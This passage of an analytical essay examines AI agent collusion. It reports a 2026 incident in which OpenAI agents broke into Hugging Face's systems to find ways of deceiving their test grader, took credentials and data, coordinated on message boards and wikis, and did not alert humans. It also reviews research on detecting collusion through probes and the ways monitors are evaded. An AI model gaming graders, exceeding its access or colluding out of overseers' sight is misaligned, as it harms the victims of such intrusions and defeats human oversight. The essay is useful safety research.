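Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models it hosts. It had logged more than 17,000 events but did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents also downloaded four private code repositories.

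### What the agents wanted

Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents soon found a shortcut for producing the flags, but they had read the paper describing the test and expected a grader to check how they had obtained each flag. They therefore looked for a general way to deceive the grader, and hoped that Hugging Face's systems held information about how the grader worked.

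Wijk and colleagues had a language model tag the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined. The model could give an agent several tags, and the investigators did not check the tags in detail.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
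| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group, or reciprocity | 21 |

OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores. A definition of collusion that requires the agents to benefit, such as Sivachandran and Paleja's, would probably exclude the incident, even though it harmed Hugging Face.

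### The causes OpenAI lists

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns that contributed to the incident: reward hacking (earning reward in a way the developers did not intend), persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt other agents' goals.

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

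OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to each other through an official tool, and believes they carried this habit over to tasks they should have done alone. Agents in training had been leaving notes for each other since May. During one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, became much more common. OpenAI says training reinforced the behaviour. That is plausible, but OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without the tool, which would show whether the tool was the source.

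In one case of an agent adopting another's goal, the agent had stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as permission and carried on.

### The German wiki

A separate group of agents had already been using public websites in a similar way. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki on 4 September 2026, documents about 18,000 posts. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety non-profit, wrote it with three co-authors. Most of the posts were on DseWiki, a largely dormant German site for programmers. The agents shared answers and ways around their restrictions while working on tasks that required several rounds of looking things up on the web.

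The authors call this collusion, by which they mean cooperation that gave the agents an edge on their task and that OpenAI had not intended. Their definition doesn't require anyone to be harmed, though in this case a moderator had to clean up the site. According to Willison's timeline, agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. When they noticed on 19 June that someone was deleting their pages, they began making backup copies.

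The posts are attributed to OpenAI's agents mainly because the agents identified themselves that way. tbreak adds that about half of their names suggested OpenAI, that their traffic came through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and that OpenAI employees had visited the wiki. According to noze, 98.5 per cent of DseWiki edits came from Azure addresses. This evidence is circumstantial, because anyone can rent Azure servers and choose a name, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used the wiki to coordinate. OpenAI told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack, and the authors also think that a different group of agents was involved.

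Volunteers soon found more such sites, but Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that most were unconfirmed and that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German one. The purpose of the wiki agents' work is also not fully clear. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes it as probably a test of hacking ability, which does not fit well with the authors' account of web look-ups.

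### Favours, penalties or a shared goal

Explicit agreement is the easiest of the three explanations to establish for the July attack, because the agents posted plans, divided up the work and asked each other to hold off or go ahead. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. The July agents resembled Anthropic's pricing agents, which used private messages to agree on minimum prices. Most of the reviewing pairs, by contrast, came to approve each other's work without discussing it.

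The July agents also shared an incentive to find a trick that fooled the grader, because a single trick would have helped every agent with an impossible task. This does not explain why they contributed to the search, since any agent that found the board could have read the others' discoveries and worked only on its own task. Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents doing this. Contributors might have expected favours in return, feared a penalty for holding back, or been inclined to help.

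Agents sometimes traded favours. One agent offered to watch over another's files if the other did the same, and the other agreed. OpenAI also describes agents offering expertise in exchange for help. But Wijk and colleagues found that explicit trades made up a very small part of the activity, and that agents mostly shared what they found with everyone. The last row of the table covers 21 agents, but it combines reciprocity with plain helpfulness, so it can't be used to tell how common reciprocity was.

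The best evidence that many agents were not helping others in order to be repaid comes from those about to finish. Some arranged for information about the grading to reach the board after they had shut down, when nobody could repay or punish them. In the terms of the reviewing example, their discount factor was zero. One wrote in its reasoning that sending the information would be altruistic. Other agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, though many of them believed they had already spoiled their chances and so had little to lose. Self-interest still had some influence. The agent that first proposed sending information after shutdown cancelled its own arrangement minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its task too high.

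The closest thing to enforcement in the published accounts is one agent pressing another to keep a promise. An agent that had agreed to a risky experiment tried to delay it by two hours. A second agent urged it to keep its commitment, arguing that the second agent's own chances were gone and that the result would save hundreds of others. The message that Wijk and colleagues reproduce contains no threat. The reluctant agent cited fairness in its reasoning and appears to have gone ahead.

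The accounts also describe no penalty for agents that refused to take part. Some withdrew from the attack, and OpenAI reports that a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. When agents ignored requests to pause, the others complained. One agent that thought someone had overwritten its work planned to restore it and post a veto, which would have repaired the damage without punishing anyone.

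Penalizing a particular agent would have been difficult, since anyone could post under another's name. On 13 July, after most of the agents had stopped running, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents adopted signatures, mainly to show who had issued an instruction. Signatures would also have made it easier to track who had helped whom, but the investigators do not report that agents used them for that.

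Threats do not seem to explain the agents' silence towards people either. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Their main reasons were that reporting was not their task, that they saw no easy way to do it, or that they raised the matter on the message board instead; fear of other agents was not among them.

On the wiki, the agents had less opportunity to build up favours or grudges. The posts appeared under more than 3,700 names, with about five posts per name, compared with nearly 60 messages and files per agent on the July board. Agents may have changed names, so some could have dealt with each other for longer than these figures suggest. noze describes agents making requests to peers and leaving tools for others to use. An agent could use such a tool without giving anything back.

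This evidence suggests that the agents had a shared goal, a common channel and a readiness to help, with some reciprocity and no known punishment. The investigators may have missed punishment, however, because it was not among the seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI. They could trace messages to the agents that wrote them, so someone with the same data could check whether agents that refused a request got fewer replies afterwards, but the transcripts are not public. A forced-deviation test would be more direct, but OpenAI has deactivated the main model and withdrawn it from research. For the wiki, the public can read the agents' posts but not the reasoning behind them.

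### Copies of one model

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The research model had been in training while agents were using the earlier message board. Its copies were therefore closer to self-play partners than to agents that two companies had trained separately.

The agent that started the main message board did not know that another had appeared about five hours earlier. Newcomers often understood very terse messages at once. Wijk and colleagues think this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents came closest to being strangers to the others, but the investigators do not compare how readily the two models joined in.

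### The Cooperative AI Foundation's lessons

In August 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems, published Anderson's analysis, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Anderson argues that a group of agents can be less safe than its members. For example, one agent reasoned that it should continue the attack because its peers were doing it. Anderson concedes that it is unclear how strongly agents influenced each other in this way, since they were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Agents could also restrain each other. When one asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent complied. But ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did.

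Anderson also warns that copies of a model are likely to go wrong together, and recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another family. METR's investigators ran into this problem because they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

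Anderson also suggests, more speculatively, that groups of rogue agents will tend towards ambitious goals. Anderson reasons that agents with such goals need more help, and that groups with persistent goals are more likely to survive attempts to remove them. Anderson acknowledges that the incident is mixed evidence for this, because the group remained focused on its test. There was some drift, since OpenAI reports that certain agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and sought access and credentials for the group.

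The argument about survival fits the facts less well. Anderson says that OpenAI wiped the original board without detecting it, but an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board in late May, and staff responding to an alert on 27 June had also identified it. The leaders of the later response did not learn how significant it was. Anderson also says that the agents later rebuilt the board, but the agents that built the July board were new runs, not survivors of the wipe. A habit reinforced in training explains the board's return better than the persistence of a group.

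Anderson's statement that there was no evidence of agents trying to report or stop the group also needs correcting. It is right about reporting, but an OpenAI account that appeared the same day describes agents acting to stop data transfers.

Finally, Anderson expects developers to struggle to prevent collusion without causing other failures. Training agents to cooperate may make them defer to a group, while rewarding each for its own contribution may lead them to take credit for others' work. Competition carries a different risk, as when Anthropic's Claude models formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business contest. Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training meant to help the models resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in a later model trained without that training. Anderson would be less worried if OpenAI's agents coordinated mainly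 because they had learned to help each other than if they had picked up a general strategy in pursuit of reward. Both explanations fit OpenAI's account, in which cooperative training created the habit and later training reinforced it.

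## Detecting coordination from actions, written reasoning and internal activity

The investigators from METR and Redwood Research could read the July agents' messages and reasoning, but only after the attack. An overseer trying to catch coordination earlier may have only a log of the agents' actions, or may also be able to read their reasoning or record the models' internal activity. Researchers have built detection methods for each of these situations, but none directly tests whether agents punish each other.

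### Regret in a seller's price log

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes auditing pricing algorithms with data they log while in use. In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington had discussed testing such algorithms on simulated inputs instead. Hartline and colleagues object that a regulator could try only a small share of the possible inputs, and that an algorithm might behave well only when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

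The audit measures regret, the extra profit a seller would have earned with different prices, taking its rivals' prices and its customers' demand in each period as given. The simplest version compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. Calibrated regret is stricter, because it looks for the best replacement for each price the seller used. If pₜ is the price in period t and uₜ(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in that period, then over T periods

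calibrated regret = maximum over σ of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)],

where σ is a rule that assigns one replacement to each price.

The table gives a seller's profit per period at three prices, calculated from the demand formula of the 2020 experiment.

| Seller's price | Rival charges 1.50 | Rival charges 1.70 | Rival charges 1.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.234 | 0.316 | 0.374 |
| 1.70 | 0.198 | 0.304 | 0.400 |
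| 1.90 | 0.136 | 0.231 | 0.337 |

Suppose both sellers charge 1.90 in half the periods and 1.50 in the other half, so each earns 0.286 on average. The best single price, 1.50, would have earned 0.304, which gives a simple regret of 0.018. Replacing 1.90 with 1.70 and keeping 1.50 would have earned 0.317, so calibrated regret is 0.031. The stricter measure matters because when an algorithm meets only the simpler standard, an opponent can manipulate it into charging more than the competitive price, as *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) shows.

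The calculation ignores any price war that a cut would have started. If both sellers always charge 1.90, each has a regret of 0.063 per period, whether its rival would have punished a cut or ignored it. The audit would therefore flag all the models that Tran and Yu trained to charge 2.00, although only some enforced that price. Flagging them is enough to protect customers, but a regulator who wants to know whether punishment sustains the price still has to force a cut in a copy of the market.

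The audit judges each seller separately, so a seller can pass no matter what its rivals do. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' example, the learning seller would pass because it responds well to its rival. The seller that draws its prices from a fixed distribution would fail because it earns about 0.37 and could have earned almost 1 by always pricing just below the learning seller.

To run the audit, a regulator needs the seller's prices and sales, and the probability with which the algorithm chose each price in each period. It doesn't need the rivals' prices. The regulator estimates what other prices would have earned by giving more weight to periods when the algorithm chose a price it rarely charges. For example, if the algorithm charges 1.70 with a probability of 1 in 20, each period at that price counts 20 times. The original method works only if every price has some chance of being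 chosen. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* relaxes this requirement by calculating the highest regret compatible with the log.

The regulator cannot see the seller's true cost, so a seller passes if its prices make sense at some plausible cost. If the other seller charges 1.90, then 1.90 is the best of the three prices in the table for a seller whose cost is at least 1.32. A seller with a cost of 1 could therefore pass by pricing as if its cost were 1.32. It could also pass by ignoring information that would lead it to charge less. Hartline and colleagues accept both gaps, but suggest that platforms that ask sellers to enter their costs could check prices against those figures.

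The audit raises false alarms because incompetent pricing also produces regret. A seller that charges less than its cost would fail the audit, although its customers benefit. The GPT-5 nano firms in Lee's markets would also fail, because they set prices so high that they lost most of their sales. The model also assumes that a price affects only the current period's sales, so the audit would wrongly find regret in a shop that keeps prices low to win repeat customers.

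The audit does not detect coordination that is in each agent's own interest. In the review game, for example, an agent's regret for accepting unchecked work would be close to zero. The overseer bears the loss, and measuring that loss requires specifying what the overseer wanted.

### Distance from the team's best result

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which the designer has written down the whole team's goal as a formula. Depending on the task, agents arrange patient transfers between hospital departments, allocate software tickets or schedule meetings. They talk for several rounds, and then each makes its choices once. Overall regret is the gap between the team's best possible joint reward and the reward it achieved, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

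A coalition can also favour itself without lowering the total. To detect this, the researchers calculate how much each agent could have gained by changing only its own choice. Coalition advantage is the average missed gain for outsiders minus the average for members. If outsiders could each have gained 0.30 and members 0.10, the coalition advantage is 0.20.

In the main experiment, two agents received a private channel in addition to the public one. The researchers tested nineteen models and compared each with a control group that had only the public channel. A language model also read the conversations and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

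| Instructions to the two agents | Models whose coalition advantage rose | Models whose conversation score rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task instructions | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise the pair's joint reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when given a private channel, even when not prompted to. The count of 11 out of 19 is weak support for this. If the channel made no difference and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 would rise about a third of the time. The researchers also note that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel. In their example of unprompted collusion, one agent tells another which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work, which most managers would welcome.

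Agents' conversations were a poor predictor of their actions. Across the nineteen models, changes in conversation score and coalition advantage had a slightly negative correlation, with and without the prompt to collude. Agents sometimes planned in text to favour themselves and then made ordinary choices, which the researchers call "collusion on paper", possibly because a coalition lacks the means to carry out its plan. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually achieved their aims, while coalitions of department agents had few useful actions and often failed.

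Offering favours did not reliably help colluders either. In the software task, some colluders presented their choices as favours to outsiders and then asked for something in return. This worked with some models and communication networks, but in the worst case the colluders' regret rose 2.77-fold because they all went for the same attractive task.

An overseer who read only the messages would flag plans that had no effect, while one who checked only the joint result would miss coalitions that took more for themselves without lowering the total. Colosseum combines both kinds of evidence, but it assumes that the overseer knows the team's goal, each agent's reward and who belongs to the coalition. In July, OpenAI would not have known who belonged to the coalition. Agents in Colosseum also act only once, so they cannot punish each other's choices in a later round, and the method cannot show whether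 a coalition enforces its plans.

### Whether the reasoning matches the prices

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and a regulator might hope to find signs of collusion in that reasoning. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, had nine models set prices for 300 rounds in the market that Fish and colleagues used. They measured in two ways how well each agent's written reasoning matched its behaviour.

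Structural faithfulness measures how closely the causal links stated in an agent's reasoning match the predictive links in the market record. A separate language model lists the causal claims in the reasoning, such as that the competitor's price affects the agent's own demand, and the researchers keep those that appear in at least five rounds. They then test statistically which variables in the market record help to predict which others. The score reaches 1 when the two sets of links match perfectly.

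Intent faithfulness compares how often an agent sounds competitive, cooperative or neutral with how often it acts that way. A price clearly below the competitor's previous price counts as competitive, a price clearly above it as cooperative, and anything in between as neutral. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the mismatch. It is 0 if the two sets of frequencies are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

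The table gives the results with two sellers, including a collusion index based on profits.

| Model | Profit index | Structural faithfulness | Intent mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
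| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

An overseer who looked for reasoning that didn't match the prices would suspect the wrong models. GPT-5 had the most structurally faithful reasoning and the second-highest profits. The four models that earned more than the Nash profit had the four smallest intent mismatches. Lee and Park report a rank correlation of −0.30 between profit and structural faithfulness, but the averages in the table give about +0.50. With nine models, either correlation could be due to chance.

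GPT-5, Sonnet and Haiku still earned more than the Nash profit when there were three sellers, though less than with two. GPT-5's reasoning was again the most faithful, this time by a simpler measure of whether the rivals an agent mentions are those whose prices are statistically linked to its own.

Both measures have trouble with a steady cartel. Prices that never change have no predictive value, so the structural measure cannot detect a seller that would retaliate against a price cut. Sonnet's low structural score may partly reflect this. In one three-seller run, it reached almost the monopoly price within 20 rounds and stayed there. If two sellers both hold the monopoly price, the intent measure would classify them as neutral. It also compares only overall frequencies, so an agent could score perfectly while saying one thing and doing another in every round.

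Lee and Park conclude that monitoring the reasoning cannot be the only safeguard against collusion, but their results support a narrower claim, that unfaithful reasoning is not a reliable warning sign. They did not ask a person or a model to read the reasoning and judge whether the sellers were colluding, and they acknowledge that a regulator could recognise coordination in the Claude models' reasoning. Readers can catch coordination that agents describe openly, as many did in the review game's private notes. Written reasoning can also mislead readers, since some of the models Tran and Yu tested wrote about price wars but never retaliated.

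### Reading the activity inside the models

Agents might hide a plan in harmless-looking messages, but they still have to process it, which may leave traces in their activations, the numbers a model computes internally while handling text. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* introduces NARCBench, a set of tests for probes that look for collusion. The researchers record activations from colluding and honest agents and find the direction that best separates them. A new agent's score measures how far its activations point in that direction. To judge a group of four, a monitor can take the highest score, or subtract the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.

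The probes train on 50 committee scenarios, called Core, in which some of the four members have private instructions to steer a vote. The second test, Transfer, covers six other kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review or manipulating a share price. In the third, Stego, one blackjack player counts cards and signals the count to a partner through table talk, using a code they agreed in private.

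The usual measure of accuracy is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On Stego, the best way of combining scores reached 0.99 to 1.00 for each of four open models. Claude Sonnet, reading only the transcripts, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs even after seeing examples from the probes' training data. However, no way of combining scores was best on every task, and a real overseer would have to choose one in advance.

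Probes need labelled examples of collusion to train on. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, avoid the need for labels by comparing agents with each other. They translate activations into words the model is disposed to output, and look for concepts that two agents share more strongly with each other than with the rest of the group. If a concept makes up 9 per cent of agent A's activity and 4 per cent of agent B's, their shared strength is √(0.09 × 0.04) = 0.06. The method then subtracts the average shared strength of the pairs that join A or B to an outsider. A concept therefore counts in full if no outsider holds it, and adds nothing if every agent holds it equally. The table gives average AUROC over four models.

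| Test | Trained probe | Comparison of agents, no labels |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.993 | 0.921 |
| Stego | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Transfer | 0.729 | 0.519 |

The comparison requires copies of one model in similar roles. In Transfer the roles differ, and agents with related jobs share concepts for innocent reasons. The method also had only one observation of each agent there, and on Core its accuracy rose from 0.78 with one observed round to 0.92 with three. It could not monitor a pair of agents that review only each other's work, because there would be no outsiders to compare them with. If a whole group colluded, the shared concepts would cancel out.

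The translated words can also show a plan's contents. In the blackjack task, the receiving agent's activations contained words for the hidden count. When the researchers swapped the internal representations of "hot" and "negative", the agent misread 57 per cent of negative counts as hot, up from 2 per cent before the swap. This is strong evidence that the agent used those representations to decode the signal.

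In the committee task, words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse were active in 86 of 100 colluders before they replied, and in 33 of the same agents when they had honest instructions. The true difference is probably smaller, because the researchers chose the words from those unusually common among the colluders. The words may also partly reflect what the agents had just read, since only the colluders had instructions to deceive.

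### Instructions, decisions and false alarms

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested this possibility by adding agents that refused an instruction to collude. A probe trained by the NARCBench method did not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). The researchers then trained a better probe by including refusers among its honest examples. It separated the two groups perfectly, but mostly by using information in the prompt. When they removed the instruction and private messages from the text the model processed, the probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

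The timing of the test matters too, because once a committee has voted, checking whether anyone chose the colluders' option gives an AUROC of 0.990. Mohsin and Rahman therefore scored their committees before the vote, whereas NARCBench scores its committees afterwards. The table shows the share of 1,000 collusion attempts that each method caught when the researchers allowed false alarms in 1 per cent of the other groups.

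| Method | Attempts caught before the vote |
|---|---|
| Checking the votes | 0% |
| Probe trained by the NARCBench method | 6% |
| Word-based classifier reading the agents' messages | 20% |
| Best language model reading the public discussion | 25% |
| Probe trained with refusers as honest examples | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents' own decisions | 45% |

To train the last probe, the researchers gave every agent the same invitation to collude and let each decide whether to join, so the probe could not succeed by detecting the invitation. It still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 when they removed the instruction. But if collusion were rare, most of the probe's alarms would be false. If 100 of 100,000 groups colluded, it would catch 45 and wrongly flag about 1,000 others.

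A monitor that detects instructions is still useful when the overseer cannot see them, for example when an attacker has hidden one in an agent's input. To test whether probes also respond to a goal that no prompt mentions, Mohsin and Rahman trained copies of a model on colluders' replies with the instruction removed. The copies voted for the colluders' option 96 per cent of the time. The better probe distinguished them almost perfectly from copies trained on honest replies (AUROC 0.995), but at its original alarm threshold it flagged 21 per cent of the honest groups as well as every colluding group. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14 per cent of colluding groups.

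In a related test, the share of attempts caught fell from 87 to 71 per cent when the researchers told all the agents that a monitor was reading their activations, and to 55 per cent when they also told the colluders to evade it. Resetting the detection threshold reversed much of this drop. The researchers did not train any agents to defeat the probe.

All these probes need access to the activations of every agent in the group. A developer has this access for its own models, but a company that rents closed models does not, and a regulator would need the cooperation of every developer whose model was involved.

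It is still unclear whether probes can detect collusion that agents develop on their own. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* reports only partial transfer to such cases. When Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe without retraining to episodes from the review game, it did no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), while a classifier that counted words in the messages reached 0.89. They attribute this to agents discussing their collusion openly. But in one of the environments tested with NARCBench's probes, agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a monitor that read the transcripts would have had little to find.

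## Training agents against retaliation and unchecked approval

A developer who controls how agents learn can try to prevent coordination instead of watching for it. Two methods from 2026 do this by changing agents' training rewards. CURB, by Sivachandran and Paleja, penalises a pricing agent for behaving differently after its rival defects. PROVE, by Luo and colleagues, applies to language models that review each other's work and rewards a reviewer for the evidence behind its verdict.

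### A penalty on responding to defection

CURB stands for Collusion Unwinding via Reward shaping and Belief injection. An agent that punishes must act differently after a defection than after cooperation, and the method measures that difference with total variation distance. If μ(a) and ν(a) are the probabilities of action a in the two cases, then

total variation distance = ½ × Σ |μ(a) − ν(a)|,

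summed over all actions. The distance is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when no action can occur in both cases. The agent then learns from

shaped reward = profit − λ × total variation distance,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Profits are in units of one firm's monopoly profit.

Suppose an agent chooses among three prices with these invented probabilities.

| Price | After the rival cooperates | After the rival defects | Difference |
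|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 1.70 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The distance is ½ × (0.60 + 0.10 + 0.70) = 0.70. With λ at 0.2, the agent loses 0.14 in every period, even when nobody defects. If two such agents both charged the monopoly price, each would still receive 0.86, more than the 0.66 each earns at the Nash price. With λ at 0.5, each would receive only 0.65.

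The experiments count a rival's price as a defection if it is below the median of that rival's recent prices. They use the last 500 periods to estimate the distance, and apply the penalty only if the agent charges less on average after the rival's low prices than after its high ones.

The penalty is not enough on its own, because two agents that ignored each other could both keep charging the monopoly price. Sivachandran and Paleja therefore add belief injection. Every 100 periods, they give each agent five invented experiences in which it cuts its price and its rival does not respond. This raises the agent's estimate of what a cut is worth.

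### The theorem and a gap in its proof

Sivachandran and Paleja first prove that any punishment scheme of Abreu's kind must produce a distance of at least

ε* = (1 − δ) × L / R,

where L is the discounted profit that a defector loses through the punishment, and R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible profit in one period. Their main theorem then says that if

λ > R / (ε* − 2α),

the only such schemes that can remain at a fixed point of learning are trivial ones, in which nobody is punished. A fixed point is a set of policies that further learning would leave unchanged. The test for defection may mislabel a share α of actions, which must be less than half of ε*.

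The theorem assumes two agents, a finite number of actions, bounded profits and a finite state that captures everything relevant about past play. Cooperation must follow a path without random choices, each policy must depend only on the current state, and the penalty must use the agents' exact probabilities. The theorem does not guarantee that the agents will charge the Nash price.

The strongest penalty in the experiments was 0.5, far weaker than the theorem requires. In the 2020 market, R is about 1 in these units. Even with no mislabelling, a threat to return permanently to the Nash price gives an ε* of about 0.33, so λ would have to exceed about 3. For a punishment of one period at the Nash price, λ would have to exceed about 60.

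The proof also has a gap. At a fixed point, the penalty is the same whichever price the agent chooses, so it lowers every entry in the Q-table equally. With a penalty of 0.14 and a discount factor of 0.95, each entry falls by 0.14/0.05 = 2.8. If retaliating was worth 19.0 and holding the price 18.8, the values become 16.2 and 16.0, and the agent still retaliates. The proof includes this unchanged ranking, but still relies on the assumption that the agent would switch to a policy that never retaliates because that policy avoids the penalty. Q-learning compares prices within each state, not whole policies, so a penalty that lowers every entry equally does not cause the switch. The penalty may still affect learning while the measured distance is changing, but the case for CURB depends on its experiments.

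### Results in simulated markets

In the 2020 market with two firms, the profit index averaged 0.88 without CURB and less than 0.01 with CURB's penalty, λ, set to 0.2 or 0.5, over 20 runs per setting. At those two settings, both firms charged about 1.47, the Nash price. A penalty of 0.05 had little effect, and 0.1 only partly lowered profits. With three firms, 0.2 was no longer enough, but 0.5 brought the index close to zero.

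Sivachandran and Paleja also tested a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. A penalty of 0.5 reduced the index to zero in this market, while hiding rivals' output from the agents reduced it only partly. CURB also greatly reduced collusion among deep Q-networks, which replace the table of values with a neural network.

With λ at 0.2, the method's penalty alone lowered profits only partly, and its invented experiences alone barely changed them. This gives some support to the view that retaliation helps keep prices high, since evidence that price cuts go unpunished had little effect while rivals could still punish them. In a forced-deviation test, ordinary agents followed a rival's price cut, but agents trained with only the penalty, with λ at 0.5, did not respond. However, there was no control with a similar penalty unrelated to retaliation, so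 some of the effect could come from disrupting learning.

Using CURB in a real market would also require a firm to estimate the demand formula. CURB's designers say it requires only that agents observe their competitors' actions, but the invented experiences include the exact profit from each price cut, which comes from that formula.

### Competition, reciprocity and unresponsive sellers

The penalty also applies to ordinary competition. Tran and Yu calculate that a firm maximising only its current profit still cuts its own price by 29 to 44 per cent of a rival's cut. Total variation distance doesn't measure how far a price moves, so a seller that always charges 1.62 after a high rival price and 1.54 after a low one has a distance of 1, the same as if it had started a price war.

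Sivachandran and Paleja point out that an agent that always charges the Nash price is not penalized. But that price changes with costs and demand. If costs fall and one firm lowers its price first, a competitor that then lowers its own price looks as if it is punishing the first firm. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) found that when the rival could see the cut, ordinary best responses accounted for a third to a half of what an uncorrected forced-deviation test would count as punishment. CURB could avoid some of this error by subtracting the competitive response, as Arslan, Kim and Xiao do, but that again requires knowing the demand formula.

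Such a penalty would even more clearly suppress useful reciprocity. In the earlier social dilemma, A cooperated with probability q after B defected and q + r after B cooperated. The total variation distance between A's behaviour in the two cases is r, which LOLA increases to make cooperation worthwhile for B. B gains by cooperating only if r is above 0.5, so a penalty that pushed r towards zero would end welcome cooperation as well as harmful collusion.

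Sivachandran and Paleja answer that the designer chooses what counts as a defection. A company could, for instance, count only reporting a partner's shortcuts as a defection, and so penalise agents that treat a partner differently for reporting theirs. That would protect honest reporting without affecting other kinds of reciprocity, but the company would have to know in advance which acts need protection.

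CURB can also miss high prices. It assumes that punishment sustains them, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute, and its designers leave open whether their signal would be informative if something else kept prices high. The models that Tran and Yu trained against tit-for-tat charged 2.00 and ignored each other's price cuts, so CURB would not penalize them. Arslan and colleagues' agents could learn higher prices even when they could not see their rival's prices, which made retaliation impossible. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that high prices can persist without threats. Only the invented experiences could lower prices in such markets, and Sivachandran and Paleja did not test that.

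### Who would train a seller this way

A seller has little reason to adopt CURB voluntarily, because the fall in the profit index from 0.88 to almost zero means each firm earns about 31 per cent less. Every agent in the experiments trained with CURB, so the experiments do not show how a firm would do if its rival refused to use it.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* notes that firms may prefer algorithms that learn to collude, since these raise profits. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) examines firms that choose which trained pricing strategy to deploy and how it should adapt. When the firms had equal costs, each type of algorithm tested had at least one Nash equilibrium with a collusive outcome.

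The law provides only a weak incentive for such training. Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) argues that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing agreements, does not prohibit collusion by programs that choose pricing rules without human intervention. It proposes a way to make such collusion unlawful. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a business up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover for breaking competition law. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) suggests that firms consider explicit anti-collusion constraints when they use language models to set prices. But the ban on collusion covers only agreements and concerted practices. The CMA may be able to address other coordination by imposing remedies after a market investigation, which does not require proof that firms reached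 an understanding.

A company whose agents review each other's work has a better reason to train them, because a bad approval usually harms the company itself. CURB would be of little use to it, though, because the reviewing agents retaliated little to begin with.

### Rewarding evidence instead of correct guesses

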